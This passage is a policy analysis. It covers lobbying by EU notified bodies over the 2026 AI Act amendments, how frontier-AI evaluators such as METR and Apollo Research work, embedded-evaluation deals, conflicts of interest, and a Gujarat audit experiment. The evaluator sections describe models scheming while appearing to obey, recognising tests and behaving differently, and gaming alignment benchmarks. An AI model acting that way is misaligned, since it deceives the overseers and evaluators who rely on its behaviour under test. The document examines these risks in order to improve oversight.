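Team-NB, the association of medical device notified bodies, wrote to the Commission on 13 October 2025, five weeks before the proposal. Its *Contribution to the Call for Evidence* warned that too few notified bodies could weaken enforcement, keep innovative products waiting and leave some member states worse served than others. The association did not ask for a delay. It blamed part of its members' high costs on frequent changes and extensions to the rules, which left companies unprepared and their files incomplete.

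The letter contains no figures. In 2022 Team-NB had counted expiring certificates and estimated how many its members could replace, which gave regulators something to check. A similar forecast for AI could have used a simple formula:

assessments per year = qualified assessors × hours available per assessor / hours per assessment

Suppose Europe had 200 assessors who could examine AI systems, each with 1,200 hours a year for the work, and each assessment took 300 hours. They could complete 800 a year, so 2,000 products would take two and a half years. These numbers are invented, but with real ones the Commission could have seen whether the main problem was too few assessors or assessments that took too long, and whether an extra year would solve it.

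Team-NB instead asked for three kinds of relief. It questioned whether the law needed such detailed qualifications for notified bodies' staff. It wanted authorities to rely on existing designations, since its members were already certifying products that contained AI. And it asked for reimbursement or compensation for extra work, including clear rules on billing for repeated tests and incomplete files. Notified bodies already charge manufacturers for assessments, and Team-NB did not explain in its letter why they need a law to charge for the extra hours. It argued that secure funding would protect notified bodies' independence, which is plausible, but the funding would also protect their income.

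BSI was more cautious about existing designations. It noted that authorities had checked whether a medical device body's staff could assess medical devices, but not whether they understood AI. This caution is credible because relying on existing designations would have helped notified bodies, although BSI was already investing in AI expertise and may have been better prepared than its competitors. It proposed that authorities treat AI as an extension of an existing designation and examine only the new skills. Although BSI wanted fixed dates for the rules, it objected to an 18-month deadline for notified bodies like itself to apply for designation, because a rushed application might strain their resources.

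### Testing the data

BSI's most specific objection was that the Commission's draft no longer listed the provisions that let notified bodies examine the data behind AI in Section A products. Under the original Act, these bodies could get access to the training and test data, run their own tests if the provider's were unsatisfactory and, as a last resort, examine the trained model itself. If the training data fell short, the provider had to retrain the system before applying again.

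BSI concluded that notified bodies would lose the right to test the data. The draft still mentioned the annex containing the provisions, so another reader might have concluded that the powers survived. The Commission called the change a technical correction. Whatever it intended, the wording left unclear whether notified bodies would keep a power that manufacturers might well have contested.

The power to examine test data matters because a good overall result can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a company tests software that detects skin cancer on 1,000 images of tumours, 900 from patients with light skin and 100 from patients with dark skin. The software finds 95% of the tumours in the first group and 60% in the second, so its overall score is 91.5%. An assessor who sees only that score will miss the problem, but one with access to the test data can calculate the result for each group.

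More testing would also bring notified bodies such as BSI more work. But legislators could compare the draft with the original Act and see what was missing, so they did not need to trust BSI's motives.

### An alliance against moving products

On 11 March 2026 nine organisations published an open letter, *Keine Fragmentierung der EU KI-Regulierung* (2026) ("No fragmentation of EU AI regulation"), against moving products to Section B. The signatories included three from the testing industry (TÜV-Verband, DEKRA and TÜV AI.Lab), as well as AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, and the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University.

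The letter argued that most EU product laws, such as those on toys, radio equipment and pressure equipment, had no specific requirements for AI. Even the laws on medical devices and machinery did not cover risks such as poor data governance. If the EU moved these products, it would have to write AI requirements into many separate laws, with no guarantee of when or whether it would finish.

Anyone can check the claim about gaps by reading the laws, and it is more credible because some signatories had no assessments to sell. Testing bodies did have a commercial interest. One set of AI rules lets them use the same specialists and procedures for many products, and BSI, which also opposed the move, said the change would reduce the role of notified bodies.

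The letter's claim that separate rules would create more bureaucracy for companies was less convincing, because DIGITALEUROPE and MedTech Europe, which represented many of those companies, had asked for separate rules. The two groups may have underestimated how far the separate laws would diverge, but they knew more about their members' costs than the testing bodies did.

### Whom each demand served

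In the table, "clients" means the companies that notified bodies assess, and "testers" means notified bodies and other testing firms.

| Party | Demand | Whom it served | In the 2026 law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGITALEUROPE | Default dates of December 2027 and August 2028 | Clients, and testers who needed a date to plan for | Yes |
| DIGITALEUROPE | All products in Section B | Clients | Machinery only |
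| MedTech Europe | Start two years after a declaration of readiness | Clients | No |
| MedTech Europe | Medical devices in Section B | Clients, and testers who wanted to avoid a second designation | No |
| BVMed | At least 24 more months | Clients | 12 months for products |
| Team-NB | Use of existing designations | Testers, and clients if it shortened queues | Partly |
| Team-NB | Less detailed staff qualifications | Testers, with some risk to public safety | No |
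| Team-NB | Compensation for extra work | Testers, probably at clients' expense | No general scheme |
| BSI | Fixed dates with no link to standards | Testers and clients, and public safety if it prevented further delay | Yes |
| BSI | Dataset testing by notified bodies | Public safety and testers | Yes |
| BSI | A simpler designation with flexible timing | Testers | Partly, but with a deadline |
| TÜV-Verband, DEKRA and others | Products kept in Section A | Public safety and testers | Yes, except for machinery |

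### What the EU decided

The negotiators had expected a deal in late April 2026, but disagreement over the product laws delayed it, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). They reached an agreement in May. The European Parliament approved the agreed text on 16 June, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), and member states' governments approved it on 29 June.

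The European Union dropped the readiness test, so the high-risk rules now start on fixed dates whether or not the standards are finished. They start on 2 December 2027 for sensitive uses, a delay of 16 months, and on 2 August 2028 for products, a delay of a year.

For some systems, the postponement will last much longer. A provider that lawfully puts one unit of a high-risk system on the market before the start date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A company that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could sell it unchanged for years. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. Many systems will lose the exemption sooner because companies often update their software, but the exemption also gives providers a reason to avoid significant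 changes.

The European Union restored every provision on dataset testing that BSI had listed. It also added the parts of the same annex on assessing a provider's quality management system and checking on it afterwards. Notified bodies therefore kept their powers over data and got a clearer role in checking how providers work.

The decision on designation was more mixed. A notified body can submit one application for both the AI Act and a product law, but only if the product law allows it. BSI had warned that the Medical Devices Regulation contained no such option, so the single application may not help bodies that assess medical devices until the EU changes that law. Notified bodies can reuse existing documents, and a body that covers several product laws needs only one designation under the AI Act. The amending regulation did not loosen the Act's rules on staff competence. It added a list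 of codes for types of AI and AI technology, which authorities will use to specify what each body may assess.

Existing notified bodies for Section A products must apply for designation by 28 January 2028. Until then, they may assess high-risk AI if authorities have already checked their independence, impartiality, integrity and staff. This rule resolves BSI's question about what these bodies could do in the meantime, but it doesn't address BSI's concern that the earlier checks did not cover AI.

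Some testing bodies may also not be designated in time. One EU recital describes the temporary power as lasting 18 months, which would end it about six months before the product rules start, although the article itself sets only a deadline for applying. If designation took as long as the average under the 2017 device rules, a body would have had to apply in April 2026 to be ready by August 2028. Existing bodies should need less time because authorities can reuse earlier findings, but one that applies on the last permitted day could easily still be waiting when the rules start.

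The new law also gave notified bodies a firmer role in assessments by the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that oversees certain AI systems, including some built on general-purpose models. The Commission had proposed that it "may entrust" pre-market tests of these systems to notified bodies. BSI asked for a predictable role, and the final text says the Commission "shall entrust" the tests to notified bodies, which providers pay directly. This applies only to systems that need an outside assessment and excludes regulated products, so for now it mainly concerns biometric systems.

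### The compromise on products

Only machinery moved to Section B. Medical devices stayed in Section A, although the Commission's separate proposal from December 2025 would move them. The European Union ordered the Commission to write equivalent AI requirements into the machinery rules so that they apply by 2 August 2028, when the other product rules start. For machinery, this addresses the open letter's concern that the requirements might arrive late or never.

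Companies also got some relief for products that stayed in Section A. By August 2027, the European Commission must specify where a product law already provides equal or better protection, and it can then limit the matching duties under the AI Act. The recital explaining this power appears only in the draft agreement, according to a negotiating table dated 8 May 2026 that also shows the Commission's proposal and the positions of the Parliament and national governments. The power was therefore probably part of a compromise between those who wanted to move more products out of Section A and those who wanted to keep them there.

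The regulation also narrowed the meaning of "safety component". AI that serves only convenience or performance no longer makes a product high-risk, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. Fewer products will therefore need an AI assessment, which reduces notified bodies' workload and potential income.

### Whether the testing bodies changed the outcome

Little suggests that testing bodies' evidence caused the delay. DIGITALEUROPE had been leading industry calls to simplify the Act since early 2025 and published detailed recommendations that June. Team-NB wrote in October, near the end of a consultation that drew 513 responses, and didn't ask for more time. BSI's paper and the open letter came after the European Commission had proposed the final dates. The Commission said that, apart from the consultations, it had relied mainly on internal analysis. Its explanatory memorandum mentions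 delays in designating conformity assessment bodies but gives no estimate of how many assessments they could complete.

In the recital that justifies the new dates, the European Union cites delays with standards, guidance and national authorities, but not a shortage of notified bodies. Such a shortage could not have explained most of the delay anyway, because the longer postponement, 16 months, applied to the sensitive uses, most of which don't need a notified body. Team-NB's warning was more relevant to products, for which the rules were postponed by only a year.

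Testing bodies may have had more influence on the details. The final text matches BSI's requests on dataset testing, fixed dates and the AI Office, and keeps most products where BSI and the open letter's signatories wanted them. But companies had also asked for fixed dates, and BSI wanted the dataset provisions from the original Act, which anyone who compared the two texts could have asked for. On products, the testing bodies had support from outside their industry but some of their clients opposed them, and the result was a compromise.

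Testing bodies did not act as industry proxies in this dispute. BSI, TÜV-Verband and DEKRA opposed their clients on the product laws, BSI resisted open-ended delay, and Team-NB asked for payments that its clients would probably have had to make. But none of their demands would clearly have reduced their own work or income. Their most useful contributions were specific claims about legal texts, which legislators could check for themselves.

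The notified bodies provided less information about how many AI assessments they could carry out and by when, although only they could answer that question well. The new timetable will not produce that information by itself. In 2023, device makers had to apply to a notified body by a fixed date to get extra time, so regulators and notified bodies could anticipate the workload. AI providers got their extra time without having to apply. The only new application deadline before the rules start applies to the notified bodies, which must decide how many specialists to hire without knowing how many companies will need assessments.

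## Evaluators of frontier AI models

The notified bodies that argued over the AI Act's high-risk rules have a formal role under European law, whereas most evaluators of frontier models work under private agreements with the companies they examine. Their field is so young that they often cannot say whether a model is safe. They are well placed to tell rule-makers when a rule requires proof that nobody can yet provide, but there is little public evidence that they have done so.

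### METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit in Berkeley, California. It measures how long and difficult a task an AI system can finish on its own, and assesses whether developers could lose control of their systems. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies give it access to their models and free tokens, the units in which they sell model use. It also gives technical assistance to the European AI Office. In its November 2025 progress report, METR (2025) told donors that each of its main lines of work could use about $5 million in 2026.

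METR's broadest exercise, reported in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at once. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. METR stated that the companies had held back nothing that mattered to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise.

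Apollo Research, based in London, tests AI models for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal of its own while appearing to obey. In December 2024, Apollo reported that several of six frontier models could do this when researchers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. By July 2026, it was testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage. Apollo was initially funded by philanthropic grants. It now also offers a monitoring tool called Watcher, so greater demand for AI oversight could bring it customers.

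The AI Security Institute is a taxpayer-funded part of the British government. It tests whether models can help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological or chemical weapons, how well models act on their own, and how easily users can defeat their safeguards. It does not need developers' money, but it relies on their cooperation because they give it access voluntarily and it cannot block a release.

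### The external evaluation duty in the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but the testing can be internal or external. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that independent experts drafted for the European Commission, sets out one way to comply.

The first draft, in November 2024, asked for independent assessment where appropriate, which gave developers a lot of discretion. By the third draft, in March 2025, independent assessment had become a separate commitment that applied before release, with an exemption for models similar to ones already shown to be safe.

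Developers objected to the Code's demands throughout. In February 2025 Joel Kaplan, Meta's head of global affairs, called them unworkable and technically infeasible. CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Google and Meta, complained in March that the third draft still contained burdensome external assessments. Companies also had a legal argument, since the Code called for more outside testing than the Act required.

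That argument was stronger than the claim of infeasibility, at least for outside testing. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes independent evaluations of unreleased models going back to GPT-4, which came out in 2023. Companies could evidently let outsiders test a model before release, but they disputed whether they should have to, and how much access and time they would have to give.

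The final text, which the Commission published in July 2025, narrowed the duty from an outside assessment of systemic risk to an outside evaluation of the model, and moved it into an appendix. The evaluators must know the relevant field, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect commercial secrets. A developer doesn't need them if its model is at least as safe as a comparable model whose risks are well understood.

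The Code also excuses a developer that cannot appoint a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days. The developer must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the model's risks are acceptable.

This exception deals sensibly with a shortage of evaluators. The duty still applies, and a developer is excused only for a particular model after a particular search. But the terms the developer offers affect whether the search succeeds. If it offers two weeks of access, no view of the model's reasoning and no right to publish, and three evaluators decline, it can report that it failed to appoint anyone, even if all three would have accepted better terms. The AI Office would need to ask the evaluators why they refused.

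Evaluators and developers have already disagreed about what most limits third-party auditing. An Anthropic employee once argued in an online discussion that strong third-party auditing was not yet a real option because nobody could do it. He cited METR's limits, and someone from METR replied that companies' willingness to share access and information was a bigger bottleneck than METR's capacity or expertise. METR had an interest in getting more access, but it was also in the best position to know its own capacity.

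Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, but Meta refused. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's duties on these models. It can demand information, have independent experts evaluate a model on its behalf, and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No public decision appears to have tested the exception for developers that cannot find evaluators, so it is unclear how hard a developer must look for them before relying on it.

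### The objections evaluators have not made

METR, Apollo Research and the AI Security Institute are not known to have publicly told a rule-maker that a requirement in the Code, California's bills or US federal guidance was unworkable, so there is no counter-proposal or response to assess. This is some evidence that they are not industry proxies, because a proxy would have had several chances to repeat developers' complaints about the Code.

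It is weaker evidence than it looks, however. METR advises the AI Office directly, and the AI Security Institute can talk to other parts of government without publishing anything, so either may have raised problems in private. Draft rules have also placed few demands on evaluators. Audit firms fought the American proposal on breaches of law when it threatened to give them new duties and liability, whereas the Code was mostly likely to bring evaluators more business.

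Some evaluators have nevertheless said publicly that certain kinds of checking do not work. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) criticises the practice of giving outsiders only the finished model, shortly before release. Apollo gives three reasons. Some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before its public release. Many risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model. And a model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

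Apollo cites a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, which arose much earlier in development than the stage at which outsiders usually run tests. If Apollo is right, a developer could satisfy the Code's duty to have its model evaluated and still learn little about the risks the duty is meant to address. This comes close to an infeasibility objection, but Apollo wants a stricter rule that would place evaluators inside the company with the same access as employees. That would also give Apollo more work and influence, so a regulator should look for support beyond Apollo's own opinion. The Hugging Face incident provides some, because the date on which the problem arose does not depend on Apollo's interests.

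Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers do not yet make structured, standardised safety claims that an outsider could verify, and that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, supports a role for outside evaluators but thinks the science does not yet justify talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Until there are methods for measuring the risk, even full access would not let an auditor certify that a developer had it under control.

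### The terms of embedding

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors some regulators place inside banks. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise on 12 September. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

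Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) followed on 15 October and said that six METR employees would work with Anthropic's internal tools. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) adds that they received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's reports, as Boero (2026) notes in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators get less access and weaker rights to publish.

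A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, and the research groups Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. The table compares three of the new arrangements with the terms OpenAI described in 2025.

| | OpenAI's outside testers, 2025 | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Models meant for release, with deeper access when an evaluation needed it | Employee-like, for six staff | Within an agreed scope, for six staff, covering training, evaluations and internal use | A handful of models and selected internal evaluations |
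| Duration | Set for each project | Continuing | Four months | Six weeks |
| Publication | Only after OpenAI's approval | No veto by Anthropic | Public reports, subject to possible delays | Transluce controls the text but cannot publish results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Part of the approval process | Anthropic can remove non-public information | OpenAI can remove confidential information | OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information |
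| Right to describe the limits | The contract terms were confidential | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last row may matter most to a regulator. The contract extracts that OpenAI published in 2025 classed the terms of the agreement and the tester's own work product as confidential. A tester with poor access might therefore have needed OpenAI's permission to explain how poor it was. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats the right to explain the conditions and limits of the work publicly as an essential part of the deal.

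Transluce exercised that right before its pilot began, stating in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff who take part and decides whether to grant their requests for further access, though Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the programme as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but notes that OpenAI presented the pilots as fulfilling the White House Accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge.

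The ban on publishing results about internal-only models leaves a large gap, given Apollo's argument that some of the worst risks arise before release. Transluce will examine at least one such model. Its full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes about access and redactions. OpenAI describes this committee as independent, but it is part of OpenAI's own governance, and a public authority would have to get the findings another way.

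Companies retain most of the power to end these arrangements. The OpenAI pilots have fixed lengths, and Transluce and OpenAI plan a deeper assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority whenever it likes. A bank cannot revoke its supervisor's authority, so Amodei's comparison fits evaluators' access better than their power. If a company ends an arrangement early, the evaluator can at least tell the public. The prospect of embarrassment may deter the company, but it is least likely to do so when the evaluator's findings would be even more embarrassing.

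The evaluators are also paid differently. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which covers its computing costs. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay the consulting company Accenture for similar work, while admitting that pooled or government funding would be better. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. That averages at least $200 million a year each, or 40 times what METR told donors one of its main lines of work could use in 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet set standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

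### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic periodically publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of them, including the August 2026 report's section on misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gave METR's verdict in October. METR's best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July, as Anthropic had said. It agreed mainly because the models were not capable enough to do much damage, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk. Some examples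 that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested.

The structure of Anthropic's argument helps explain why someone might accept its conclusion but not its proof. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases its misalignment case on eight claims. One is that severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour generally and is still unknown to Anthropic is "very unlikely". Four arguments support this claim: experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, how Anthropic trained these models, and the results of its alignment tests. Anthropic judges that two of the four make such misalignment only "somewhat unlikely".

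Four modest arguments can add up to a strong one if they are independent. Suppose hidden misalignment starts at even odds, and each argument cuts the odds by two-thirds. Together they cut the odds to 1 in 81, a probability of about 1%. But suppose the models behave well partly because they recognise tests, and this undermines all four arguments in the same way. They then count as one argument, and the probability is 25%. The numbers are invented, but Anthropic lists as a limitation of the report that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

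METR (2026) had reached a similar split verdict in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic had surveyed its staff about how they used the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

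Sample size matters here as it did for ballast water. If all 20 people surveyed say that a model cannot do their job, up to 14% of all staff could still say otherwise, at 95% confidence. Even a unanimous answer from thousands would show only what staff believed, and METR's earlier research had found that people are poorly calibrated on such questions.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Under a rule that required proof before release, the lack of such reports could not have counted, because it becomes evidence only after many people have had the model for a while.

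In November, after gaining much deeper access, METR published a third review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models had been low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had written that threshold and had changed it since its previous risk report. Although no law was involved, METR was contesting how Anthropic had applied its own rule.

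### More access, less evidence in public

The agreement for the October review let Anthropic veto publication or redact any part of the review. Anthropic did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments. Under the newer agreement, Anthropic has no veto, but it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

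The difference probably has more to do with what METR saw than with a change of attitude. Jurkovic and colleagues had worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report and called their review relatively lightweight. The November team had extensive non-public data, and Anthropic said it made the redactions because some of that data could have helped its competitors. Deeper access probably made METR's judgement more reliable, but it also left outsiders less able to check it.

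METR reduced the problem by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure how to combine it. Readers know which evidence was withheld, but cannot tell whether another expert would have interpreted it differently.

Redaction would be a particular problem if METR ever objected that a safety rule was unworkable. Anyone could check the ballast water panel's sampling formula, so it didn't matter much who raised the objection. But an embedded evaluator who told a regulator that a safety test could not work might have learned this from a company's secret training data. The regulator would then have to trust the evaluator or get the power to see the same data.

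### Two uses for the same finding

METR's October verdict could support opposite decisions. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that a model's risk of causing a catastrophe is 1 in 10,000, and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100. The average is:

0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.00109, or about 1 in 900

The evaluator can truthfully say that the risk is probably low, because the most likely figure is 1 in 10,000. But the average is 11 times higher, and almost all of it comes from a less likely, higher figure.

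A rule might allow a model if its most likely level of risk is below 1 in 1,000, while another might require 95% confidence that the risk is below that limit. On the same evidence, this model passes the first rule but fails the second, because the evaluator has only 90% confidence.

A developer could use the finding to argue for the looser rule. If the best available evaluator cannot rule out misalignment even when it thinks the risk is low, then requiring developers to rule it out would effectively ban every frontier model, including safe ones. The regulator could instead require a best estimate, continuous monitoring and a new review whenever the model's abilities grow. The new reviews would be essential because METR agreed with Anthropic mainly on the grounds that the models had limited capabilities, and that reason gets weaker as models become more capable.

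Someone more worried about catastrophe could use the same sentence to argue for withholding the model, because the developer has not met the burden of proof if nobody can rule out misalignment. With an average risk of 1 in 900, withholding the model is the better choice if a catastrophe would do more than about 900 times as much harm as withholding it needlessly. Many would readily accept that ratio for a disaster that killed millions of people. Others would answer that the 10% is a guess, and that a small change in it could reverse the decision.

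Keeping a model from the public may also leave most of the danger in place. In its risk report, Anthropic claims that catastrophic harm from outside customers' use is unlikely compared with harm from its own internal use. A regulator who accepted that claim would have to restrict the company's internal use of the model, or its training, because a ban on sales would mostly address the smaller risk.

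METR's reviews also point to a third course, improving the evidence. In May, METR recommended larger surveys with more detailed answers and asked Anthropic to report other signs that would show sooner how quickly AI was progressing. An honest broker might do this, since it adds an option without deciding how much risk is acceptable. It is also the only one of the three courses on which an evaluator clearly has more authority than a regulator.

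### The dispute over METR's ties

Gyges published his critique on 16 September, after Amodei's promise and before Anthropic announced the terms. He begins with METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He argues that a financial auditor with comparable ties to a client would have to withdraw.

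Gyges also examines METR's funding. METR has received $10 million through a programme at RAND, a research organisation, and the programme's money came from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of work on AI risk. Coefficient's main donors are investors in Anthropic, and its former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, now works there and is married to the company's president, Daniela Amodei. Gyges suspects that the money was always meant to reach METR, but concedes that he cannot prove it.

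The financial connection is real but indirect. It doesn't show that a donor tried to influence a review, and a donor with a stake in Anthropic might want an honest warning about its models. Still, investors who also fund the evaluator have a conflict of interest that outsiders can't measure. METR's policy is to reduce such conflicts where it can and disclose the rest in its assessments.

METR replies that it takes no funding from frontier developers, which is true of cash. Gyges objects that it accepts free tokens, which he thinks could be worth millions of dollars. OpenAI's own practice supports treating tokens as payment, since in 2025 it listed credits for using its models among the forms of compensation it offers assessors. Tokens used to test a developer's model are not a fee in any ordinary sense, because an evaluator needs access to the model it tests. But METR also uses donated tokens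 for its general research and engineering, where it would otherwise have to buy them or something in their place.

His point about size is easier to assess. METR had told the press that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Six people can check whether a company's argument is coherent, or whether its monitoring covers what the company says it does. They cannot watch everything the company does, so a report of no problems from them would be weak evidence that no rare problem had occurred.

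Curi (2026) reported further personal and career ties in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. A METR spokesperson replied that Christiano joined the board only after the investigation had ended.

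That answers the charge that the investigator's spouse held the post during the inquiry. It leaves open when the two sides began discussing the appointment, which would also matter under a strict conflict rule. AI companies and safety officials defend career moves more generally by arguing that the research community has always been small and that people who have built frontier models are well suited to testing them. Rules against such moves would exclude many of the most capable evaluators, at least for now. OpenAI's new protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which address part of the problem without a ban.

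Other critics suspect evaluators of the opposite bias. Curi reported that people had criticised some evaluators, including individuals at METR, for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has long funded work on catastrophic risks from AI. An evaluator from that background might exaggerate the danger and favour strict rules. Some White House officials and AI executives think the existing evaluation groups are too close to the leading companies. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) describes similar doubts about the field's independence, as well as doubts about its science.

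METR could still be biased even though both sides accuse it, since it could lean one way on some questions and the other way on others. The same social circle could make its staff too trusting of Anthropic's researchers and too worried about AI in general. However, its three reviews do not fit either suspicion well. METR twice called Anthropic's evidence inadequate and then suggested that the company had missed its own warning threshold, which an industry proxy would have had little reason to do. It also agreed each time that the risk was low, which makes it unlikely that METR was determined to raise the alarm.

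A sceptic can reply that METR criticised Anthropic on points where criticism carried little risk and agreed with it on the important ones. Nothing in the three reviews gave Anthropic a reason to stop using a model. The harder test will come when METR believes that a model is too dangerous to use and the company disagrees. METR has not yet faced that test in public.

These suspicions would also affect how people interpreted an objection that a rule was unworkable. If METR told a legislature that no developer could prove its models safe, Gyges might see this as an excuse for Anthropic, and critics of effective altruism as an argument for halting AI development. METR could answer both by separating this claim from any advice on what to do about it, and by reporting which tests it had tried and how they had failed. Under its current terms, it might need Anthropic's permission to publish those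 details.

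## Arrangements meant to keep evaluators independent

When an AI evaluator that relies on developers for access or money tells a regulator that a rule is unworkable, the regulator has to wonder whether a developer's interests shaped the answer. A large experiment in India found that assessors measure much more honestly when someone other than the company being assessed chooses, pays and checks them. Nobody appears to have run a similar experiment on assessors' advice about rules.

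### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered factories that could cause heavy pollution to submit yearly environmental audits. Many of these factories hired and paid a private auditor, who had to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the air and wastewater. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat.

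About half of the factories were chosen at random, and each was randomly assigned an auditor. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees (about $900), which was enough to cover the work. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year the fund also rewarded accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

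The other factories kept the old system, under which many audit reports were false. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, while repeat measurements found that 59% did. Auditors tended to report numbers just below the limit, and some probably took no samples. Factories paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, which was less than proper sampling would have cost.

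Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much readings normally vary). The dirtiest factories made the largest cuts. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst polluters, so accurate reports put these factories at the greatest risk.

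Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution where the fund paid them. The improvement therefore did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

The old system had several safeguards that people now propose for AI. Auditors needed a certificate, which they had to renew every two years and could lose for inaccurate reports. A firm could audit the same factory for at most three years in a row, and each team could audit at most 15 factories a year. These rules did little good while factories chose their auditors and the regulator barely looked at the reports.

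Duflo and colleagues tested the new system as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each part. They argue that the parts support each other. If factories can still choose their auditors, for example, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone repeats a few of their measurements. They also found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonuses helped.

### From honest readings to honest advice

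The auditors in Gujarat reported pollution levels and were not asked whether the limits were achievable, but their false reports would have misled anyone who tried to find out. A regulator who believed that only 7% of factories exceeded the particle limit would have thought the limit easy to meet. A credible objection that a limit is unachievable therefore requires honest measurement, though that alone is not enough.

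The experiment's methods would be harder to apply to advice. An accuracy bonus requires a correct answer to compare with the auditor's, and in Gujarat the engineering colleges supplied one within weeks. If an evaluator says that no developer can pass a test by 2028, it may take years to find out whether that was right, and if the regulator drops the test, we may never find out.

Random assignment removes an evaluator's need to please a particular client, but an objection to a rule may still help every company the evaluator could be assigned to. An evaluator paid from a central fund could still prefer rules that give it more work or less liability.

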